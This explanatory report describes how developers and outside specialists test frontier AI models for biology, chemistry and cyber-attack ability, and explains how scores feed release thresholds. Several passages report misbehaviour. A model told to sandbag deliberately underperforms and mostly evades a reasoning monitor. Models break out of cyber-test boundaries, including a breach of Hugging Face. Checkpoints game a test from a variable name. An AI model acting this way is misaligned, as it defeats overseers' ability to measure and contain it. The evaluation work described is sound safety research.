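# Specialist outside evaluators for biology, chemistry and cyber testing of frontier AI models

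## What is divided between developers and specialist testers?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The knowledge that makes such a model useful to a virologist or a security engineer could also help someone culture a dangerous virus or break into a hospital's computers, so developers test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. They report the tests and the resulting safety decisions in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Developers do much of this testing themselves, but for the most demanding tests in biology, chemistry and cyber attack they often bring in outside organisations that specialise in one field. Several governments also run their own testing institutes.

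Testing is divided into broad screens and deep domain tests. For a broad screen, a developer or institute runs its own set of tests on every new model, covering many kinds of risk. Specialists in a field, such as virology or software exploitation, build a deep domain test to examine that field at length or with expert help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both kinds of test for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's staff tested the model in many areas, including biology, hacking, AI research, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse) and conduct with users under 18. Two specialist evaluators, outside organisations that test models in one field, added deep tests of biology and cyber attack.

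Those two were SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tests how well models can attack computer systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) tests models in cyber, chemical-biological and other security areas under voluntary agreements with developers.

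### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written about a year after the institute was founded, describes several techniques. In the cheapest, software puts a set of questions to the model, and a second language model grades the answers using marking schemes written by domain experts. In an agent evaluation, the tester gives the model tools and a multi-step task. Cyber testers often use the "capture the flag" format, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists interact with the model themselves, following a set scenario or pursuing an open-ended goal.

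The most direct measure of misuse risk is a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, for instance with only an internet search. Even these studies have to use a harmless substitute task, because nobody can safely ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Question sets are less direct still, and UK AISI warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

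### Why a low score may show little

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, software tools, computing budget and choice of model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

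The computing budget alone can change the results of cyber testing. Testers count it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of models on the same tasks with larger and larger budgets. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The researchers also estimated the longest task that the newest models complete four times in five, measured in hours of skilled human work. It rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so a fixed cap understates the latest model's abilities most. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The researchers suggest that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own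 work, as it can by running an exploit.

Refusals distort scores more on biology question sets. Developers train released models to decline dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI recorded a score of 63% for Astra, well below the 80% it uses as an expert baseline. Counting every refusal as correct raised the score to 90%, which is an upper bound because the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong anyway. A cleaner solution is to test a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, which SecureBio calls "railfree".

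Success on a test therefore shows that a model has the ability, provided that the model had not already seen the answers and the testers had not tuned their prompts on the tasks they scored. Failure gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI says that longer runs, further training or different tools could bring out more ability than its own results and those of its outside testers show.

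### From a score to a release decision

Developers use these results to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which their own safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes a process in which the developer first assesses whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, then assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outside testers can contribute to either assessment.

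OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. In cyber, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it, and must start doing so during development for a Critical model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether to deploy.

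No formula links test scores to these levels. For most of its laboratory-skill tests, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold at the score of an expert in the 80th percentile. For three newer tests of biological design, it set thresholds largely through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. Where the evidence is unclear, the company has tended to assume the higher level. In 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and it later confirmed that level. This approach depends heavily on testers trying hard enough to make a finding of "not capable" believable.

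### Depth against coverage

Thorough testing takes expert hours, model access and time before release, so UK AISI planned its testing in tiers. The first tier, automated tests, can cover many areas and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second adds hand-made elicitation and some expert red teaming, and takes one to two weeks of testing. The third involves full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks. Specialists may have less time than that. SecureBio, for example, had access to pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026.

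When the testing window is limited, testing one danger more thoroughly leaves less time for the others. Red teamers usually try each scenario only once, and UK AISI considers uplift studies too slow to run in every field. In UK AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same amount, so every further gain on a hard task takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

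Hiring specialists loosens this constraint, since virologists and hackers can work on the same model in the same week, but doesn't remove it. Experts in each field still have to divide their hours among its areas, and coverage matters there too. UK AISI found that models' performance varied greatly from one area of cyber to another, so a poor result in one is weak evidence about the rest. All the outside teams also rely on the same developer's staff for access and technical help, and they face the same release date.

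The tiers save resources by using a less intensive test to decide where a more intensive one is needed. This works only if the first test catches every danger that warrants a closer look, and UK AISI listed possible false negatives among its open questions. Dividing the work can also leave gaps, which are risks, checks or duties that each party omits or assumes another has covered. UK AISI chose its areas partly to avoid duplicating efforts elsewhere, which is a sensible use of public money but leaves nobody to notice if those efforts are inadequate.

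### Why each side keeps its share

Few people both know a dangerous field deeply and can get the most out of an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers can use specialists to draw on that knowledge without keeping a large permanent team for every possible risk. Some of the relevant material is also classified or hazardous, and a government institute can use intelligence about real attackers that a company does not have.

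Specialists can also run tests that the developer does not control. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares a model's results on them with its results on shared tasks, which can reveal whether the model has learned the shared ones. It withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. It also leaves hazardous details out of its public reports. Independence matters too because a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe. Outside testing reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the developer still decides what access to give and often pays for the testing.

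Developers run the broad screen themselves mainly because they can start earlier and move faster. OpenAI based its warning about Astra's cyber ability on internal evaluations from the previous few days, and had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. Its staff can test checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, long before an outside team could sign for access. They can also read the transcripts. In one protein-binding test, OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints of Astra had worked out how many correct answers each question had from a variable's name, and this contributed to its decision to retire the test. Some experiments also need computing infrastructure that few organisations outside the large laboratories have.

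### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* sorts the company's work with outside testers into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing by subject-matter experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. Such teams evaluated GPT-5, released in August 2025, on long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results. Cyber and biology testers could use the model both with and without its safety measures. Several other organisations could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where testers may find evidence that it is underperforming on purpose.

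In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders judge whether they were sound. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and alter. An attacker might retrain it for biological or cyber misuse, so OpenAI's staff did this retraining themselves to estimate the worst case. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat the work. Over several weeks, reviewers studied the method and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and gave reasons for rejecting others. A review can find a flaw in a test's design, but because the reviewers do not run the model, they are much less likely to find an ability that the developer's own elicitation missed.

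For expert probing, OpenAI invited a panel of biologists to try their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The biologists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave usable step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. Their scores are informed opinion about uplift, which takes fewer resources to gather than measurements from a trial but is weaker evidence. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, a term it reserves for attacks on specific safeguards.

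### From GPT-4 to 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The British government's AI Safety Institute began work that November, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that governments have a role in setting risk thresholds. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of safety institutes, which now focuses on the science of evaluation, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By that September, OpenAI's joint work with the American and British governments had expanded from measuring models to attacking the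 safeguards on finished products, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

Testing methods were also changing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, describes an earlier period when many evaluators treated a model as a chatbot and simply asked it questions. Agents with tools and large budgets need a different kind of test. In the summer of 2026, the tests themselves became dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Two weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company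 was revising its Preparedness Framework.

In September OpenAI proposed outside assessment throughout a model's development. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists four areas: the company's overall safety arguments, its safeguards, dangerous capabilities (chemical, biological, cyber and self-improvement), and investigations of serious misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Some assessments could last weeks or months. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors who would work inside the company. They will study alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Neither SecureBio nor Irregular is among them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026),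 critics said the access was narrower than OpenAI had promised.

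## What do biology specialists add to a developer's own tests?

OpenAI and SecureBio both tested GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 322 questions that SecureBio wrote, and both found that the model scored far above expert virologists. SecureBio also gave Astra long computer tasks, checked what it would refuse and had its own biologists examine it by hand. That work gave a fuller picture of Astra's abilities, but OpenAI's published reasons for its safety rating do not depend on it. SecureBio had a more visible effect two months later, when it found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refused one dangerous task, and OpenAI supplied a version that always refused it.

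### OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold

The High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. OpenAI assumes that one of a novice's main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. It therefore uses four question sets on laboratory skill and compares the model's scores with those of PhD-level scientists.

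The VCT is one of the four. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI uses a threshold of 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score.

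ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, which OpenAI adapted from a multiple-choice set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question contains a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added and describes the failed result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions covering all five stages of creating a biological threat. The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure.

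For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures that they had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online. They then wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failure it caused. Twelve other experts took the test to set the human baseline.

| Test | Expert-based threshold | Astra, refusals marked wrong | Astra, refusals left out | Astra, refusals marked correct |
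|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

OpenAI published two sets of scores, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as correct. A short calculation from these two sets, shown below, gives the scores with refusals left out.

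OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treats it as High. It is considering retiring two of those three, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may now score too high for the questions to distinguish between them. The VCT would then be the only remaining test on which Astra is above the threshold. Some of the specialist's contribution is therefore already part of the developer's own tests.

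The VCT also provides better evidence than the other test that would remain. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, judged it substantially more informative about real-world risk than the FutureHouse questions, because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens. They doubted that the errors planted in ProtocolQA resemble real ones, and pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI's open-ended version is harder than the original but has the same weakness, so Astra's low score on it offers limited reassurance.

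### Three ways to score a refusal

Both organisations ran the VCT on Astra, but their published scores are not directly comparable because they treat refusals differently. OpenAI reports 55.78% when a refusal earns nothing and 63.11% when every refusal counts as correct. If refused questions really did score zero, the difference of 7.33 percentage points is the share that Astra refused. It then answered 92.67% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was

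0.5578 ÷ 0.9267 = 0.602, or about 60.2%.

SecureBio scores models this way, leaving out refusals, and its own run gave 57.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining 2.4-point gap, because SecureBio repeats the test at least ten times and reported GPT-5.5's score with a margin of only 0.3 points. The gap more plausibly comes from a difference in model version, settings or the method of detecting refusals.

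The assumption that refusals scored zero could also be wrong. If Astra sometimes declined a question but still gave the right answer, those responses would raise OpenAI's lower score, and the calculation would overstate the accuracy of the answers given without a refusal. For that accuracy to be 57.8%, about 5% of all responses would have to be refusals that still gave the right answer.

None of this affects the comparison with experts on the VCT, since every version of the score is far above 31%. On the tacit-knowledge test, however, whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold depends on how refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63%, and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct gives 54 out of 60, or 90%, and leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%.

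A later release lets us check those two figures. On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers the same four areas of laboratory skill. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the model has the same weights as Astra but a looser limit on what it will answer. It refused 9.4% of the tacit-knowledge questions, while Astra refused 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% with refusals marked wrong and 85.0% with refusals marked correct. The scores are based on the most common of 32 answers to each question, so they don't match the refusal rates exactly.

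Because the weights are the same, Astra's underlying ability on this test probably lies between those two scores, which fall on either side of the 80% threshold. Astra's adjusted scores, 86% and 90%, were therefore both probably too high. Leaving out refusals assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, and here it seems to have done worse.

This assumption is less safe the more often a model refuses. On another of SecureBio's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions and still outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. A helpful-only model avoids the problem, and OpenAI used one for its tests of the Critical threshold in biology. But the VCT scores that both organisations published for Astra came from versions that could refuse.

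### SecureBio's wider set of knowledge tests

According to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by SecureBio researcher Cai (2025), SecureBio designs each test to measure one ability. It can then combine tests to cover a particular route to harm, and recombine them if the threat changes.

Several of its knowledge tests extend the VCT. VCT-v2 is an update that is harder to pass with shortcuts. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers basic techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on the groups of viruses that an expert panel considered most worrying for misuse. World-Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and graders check each answer for required and prohibited points.

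The table shows SecureBio's scores, with refusals left out, for three OpenAI models that it tested before their release in 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | 57.8% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB | 53.2% | about 68% | 59.2% |

Astra's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had seen at the time, but the model did no better than its predecessor on dangerous human pathogens and clearly worse on rare expert knowledge. A reader who saw only the VCT scores would conclude that each new model knew more biology than the last.

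Astra also scored 57.7% on VCT-v2, almost exactly its score on the original. A model that relied on clues in the wording of the answers would probably have done worse on the new version, so the similar scores support OpenAI's result as well as SecureBio's. OpenAI could not have obtained this evidence by rerunning the original test.

Test settings can produce small differences between models, so such differences need caution. OpenAI first reported Astra's WCB score as 61.6% and corrected it to 59.2% on 30 October. According to Infobae, web search was on in the original run but off for the comparison models. The correction is as large as the unexplained gap between the two VCT results.

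The GPT-5.5 scores have a similar problem because they come from a pre-release version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts Sol's WCB score about nine points above GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored roughly 59% rather than the 53.2% in the earlier report. Part of the apparent jump between the two models therefore comes from a change of version or set-up.

SecureBio can reduce such problems by running every model through the same process. Its public dashboard compares models from nine companies, tested with identical configurations. Developers rarely provide this kind of comparison. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that outsiders seldom knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests, except for public benchmarks that were already too easy.

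### Multi-step tasks on a computer

Cai describes the VCT as limited because it measures only answers to single questions. Someone trying to misuse biology would have to plan, use specialised software and correct mistakes over many steps. SecureBio tests these abilities by giving the model tools and a goal and scoring what it produces.

ABC-Bench has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting a DNA order past a supplier's safety screening, and programming a laboratory robot. ABLE follows a protein-design project through nine steps, from writing the plan to choosing the best candidates. In ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a biological AI tool after reading a scientific paper about it. The Advanced Screening Evasion test focuses on how DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences before making the DNA. The tests run on computers, but Cai reports that SecureBio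 has also checked some model-generated protocols in a real laboratory.

Astra's gains were clearer here than on the knowledge tests. On six ReproBAIT tasks, its helpful-only version recovered 83% of the original tools' published performance, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 69%. (SecureBio's earlier report gave Sol an average of 82%, so scores from different reports can't be compared directly.) The two versions of Astra were also the first models in SecureBio's tests to produce designable proteins within the time and computing limits. A protein structure is designable if some amino-acid sequence should fold into it.

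On screening evasion, the helpful-only version of Astra set a record of 0.728, just above the 0.726 scored by the helpful-only version of Sol. One of Astra's responses was the first to earn full marks for both its strategy and its success against the screening. SecureBio's experts added judgements about both models that an automatic score could not have supplied. They doubted how efficient and reliable Astra's approach would be, and left open whether it would work in practice. Sol had reliably found a known way past one commercial screening algorithm, but the experts judged that a malicious actor would find it inconvenient to carry out.

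The Sol assessment also shows why specialists test a model both with and without its safeguards. The helpful-only version set a record on the screening task, while the version intended for release refused it outright. SecureBio needed both versions to show that the model had the ability and that its safeguards kept it from users. None of OpenAI's four High tests measures this, because they contain only questions about laboratory work.

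### What biologists learned by talking to the models

SecureBio's experts also question models in open-ended conversations. SecureBio reports that three biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They tested how willing the model was to answer high-risk questions and how much it knew. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the assessment, so the answers reflect the model's own training.

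GPT-5.5 usually discussed risky topics in general terms and held back practical detail. The biologists thought this would limit its help to novices, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from general direction on research and tools. Presenting a request as harmless sometimes weakened a refusal. The biologists did not systematically try to break the safeguards, so they could not say how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user.

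In one conversation, a biologist gave the model a set of samples and a research aim from an unpublished study, so it could not have copied its answers from a published paper. The experiments it proposed largely matched those the researchers had gone on to do, and it correctly interpreted two figures from their results. In another case, the model misread a paper and kept defending the mistake until the expert pointed it out. Observations like these can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, though they do not measure uplift.

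The most useful finding about GPT-5.5 was that its refusals sometimes still contained useful answers. In ABC-Bench's screening task, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. In every run of one ABLE task, it stated a refusal but still earned points. It often declined the request, suggested a safer alternative and then did work that met much of the original goal. The three biologists noticed the same pattern in their conversations with the model.

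A safety test that records only whether the model declined would count these responses as successes, and SecureBio's capability scores leave them out. Both methods hide any help the responses contained. Someone has to read the full response to find that help, and on dangerous topics the reader has to know enough biology to recognise a useful answer.

SecureBio's experts tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, though it still needed human judgement. With OpenAI's filters off, Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers. SecureBio also tests refusals systematically with BioTIER, a set of prompts that includes some a model should answer and some it should refuse.

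### Did the extra depth change a decision?

The main OpenAI test that SecureBio repeated on Astra was the VCT. SecureBio's new findings were the matching score on VCT-v2, the mixed results on other knowledge tests, the gains in rebuilding tools and designing proteins, and the unusually successful response on screening. As far as OpenAI's published reasoning shows, it would have rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and ruled out the Critical level without SecureBio's work. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 as High, and it based the same rating for Astra on its own four tests. It ruled out Critical using four other tests, one developed by the company Dyno Therapeutics and three built on unpublished data from outside scientists.

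Outside confirmation still has some value, and Ho and Berg suggest that third-party results may deserve more trust because developers have an incentive to under-report. It adds less when the developer has already assumed the higher risk level, as OpenAI had. It would matter more if OpenAI wanted to move a model to a lower level or argue that a model was still below Critical.

The clearest case of a specialist's finding leading to a change came with the next model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the biological filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. Sometimes this version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that this help could also apply to harmful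 sequences. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request.

The order of events suggests that SecureBio's report prompted the change, or at least contributed to it. OpenAI gives a broader reason in the GPT-6.2 system card: it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks. Its own tests may therefore have shown the same problem. The practical effect was limited because every version with the full production safeguards had blocked the task throughout, so an ordinary user would not have received this help. The update restored a second layer of protection, which matters if someone gets around the filters or OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer.

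SecureBio's capability results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed again. The model scored about 61% on both versions of the VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, and improved slightly on human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and rare expert knowledge, and its helpful-only version scored 69.8% on screening evasion, down from 72.8%. The helpful-only version outperformed the published tools on some ReproBAIT tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI's own High tests showed a slight decline.

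Other outside testers reached different conclusions about the same model. Sequitur Research found large improvements on a simulated laboratory project. Turner (2026) explains in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the project would take several weeks and that the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes, with no guidance once it had started. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for that test. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a helpful-only version of the model and found it weak at combining known concepts into novel ones.

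The pattern suggests to thezvi that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-6 Astra give this some support. When OpenAI told that model to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. But these experiments show what the model can do when instructed, so they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed unprompted in the biology tests.

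A simpler explanation is that the testers measured different abilities. A model can become better at running a long laboratory project without knowing more virology or having more original ideas. In that case the specialists' results are compatible, and together they describe the model better than any single result does.

All of these assessments leave out the physical part of the work. Ho and Berg note that question sets do not test manual skill gained through practice, or whether an attacker could get into a suitable laboratory. They add that answering sceptics on these points would probably take trials in which people do real laboratory work. OpenAI mentions earlier uplift studies of this kind and says that further ones could change its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

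## What do cyber specialists add?

Irregular and OpenAI got different results when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into hardened systems, which have layers of defence that make flaws difficult to exploit. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts saw the model build working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular tested a much wider range of areas, including phones, network intrusions and avoiding detection, while OpenAI's staff tested more deeply the ability that mattered most for OpenAI's safety rating of the model.

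### From quizzes to real software

The first cyber tests for language models were multiple-choice quizzes. According to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, testers then borrowed harder but often unrealistic capture-the-flag puzzles from hacking competitions, and later wrote tests of single skills, such as exploiting one flaw in a program. The older forms are still in use. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for example, combines more than 10,000 knowledge questions with hacking puzzles, attack-and-defence contests and simulated networks.

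The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had retired its internal capture-the-flag set because models scored too high on it.

Single tasks are also a poor test of whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. An intruder has to find a way in, work out how the network is laid out, move between machines and stay unnoticed, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. When Irregular tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model sometimes identified the right approach but failed to act on it. Irregular judged that the model was not a dependable offensive tool.

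Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, combine these steps. Their designers usually plant the weaknesses, so they know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is. When a model is tested on real software, it may find a flaw that nobody knew about, but if it fails, evaluators may not know whether the task was possible.

### Irregular's three suites

Each of Irregular's Atomic Challenges has a single goal in one of three areas: attacking a simulated network, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading security and monitoring tools. In its task-level tests, Irregular limits the number of interactions and uses the capture-the-flag format, so no grader has to judge the result. It writes most of its challenges in-house to keep the solutions out of training data. The results show which individual skills a model has, but not whether it can combine them.

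*CyScenarioBench* describes how Irregular designs its benchmark of the same name. The company studies real incidents and maps the attackers' choices as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated organisation with websites, monitoring tools and artificial employees, some of whom are easier to deceive than others. The model being tested has to choose a route, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its mistakes.

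Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks underestimate risk, but its own observation suggests they overestimate it, because a model that can do each part but not the whole will look more dangerous on such tests than it is. The scenarios correct for this, though Irregular acknowledges that they can't fully reproduce a real organisation or its defenders. They also don't yet fully cover several AI agents working together. Because the model works alone, its score doesn't directly measure how much it would help a beginner.

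To rate a scenario's difficulty, Irregular divides it into steps and scores each step from 0 to 10 on five skills: finding flaws, exploiting them, gathering information, staying hidden and deceiving people. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* gives the formula for combining the scores, where *n* is the number of skills and *cᵢ* is the score for each:

step difficulty = ln(Σ e^*cᵢ* − (*n* − 1))

A step's difficulty depends mostly on the hardest skill it requires. If two skills each score 3.0 and the rest score zero, the step scores about 3.7 rather than 6. Irregular combines the steps in the same way, then adds a fifth of a separate score for planning and coordination, so planning can add at most two points. These ratings describe difficulty for people, and models may struggle with different things. For example, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol had clear limitations in coordinating an operation,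 which adds relatively little to the difficulty score.

FrontierCyber, which Irregular introduced in June 2026, tests models on real phones, databases, browsers and other software. Irregular sets the target system, the goal, the starting position and the time or token budget, but doesn't tell the model how to get in. Many targets are current versions with no known way in. Others are older versions with a known flaw, which test whether the model can exploit a flaw rather than find one. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes this as a compromise between puzzles with known answers and open-ended searches for new flaws, where results depend on luck and are hard to compare.

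The main difficulty is interpreting a model's failure. Before each test, Irregular rates the challenge as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite, based on features such as the target's defences, how closely experts have already examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) points out that these ratings are guesses, which Irregular has to check against the models' results.

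Irregular also records partial progress. For example, it may install an app with a unique name on a phone and check whether that name appears in the model's reasoning. A browser should not be able to tell which apps are installed, so the name's appearance is strong evidence that the model has got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal.

### Irregular's results on Astra

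Astra did much better than Sol on the two harder suites. The results in the table are from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and some of the counts are from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
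| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | none solved | none solved |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

On FrontierCyber, Astra found zero-days (flaws unknown to a product's makers) in widely used software and mobile devices. One let someone without an account read and change data in a popular cloud database. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects responsible. It estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. Overall, it judged that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

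Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but its ability to evade detection hardly changed in these tests. It solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and its perfect averages in the other two areas imply that both failures were in evasion. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in an earlier round of testing.

Irregular's predicted difficulty bands didn't match what these models found difficult. Sol succeeded slightly more often on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The Elite label may be no more reliable than the others.

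Seven Elite challenges are also too few to show that Astra can't solve that kind of problem, though failing all seven makes a high success rate unlikely. If Astra had an independent one-in-three chance of solving each challenge, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time ((2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06).

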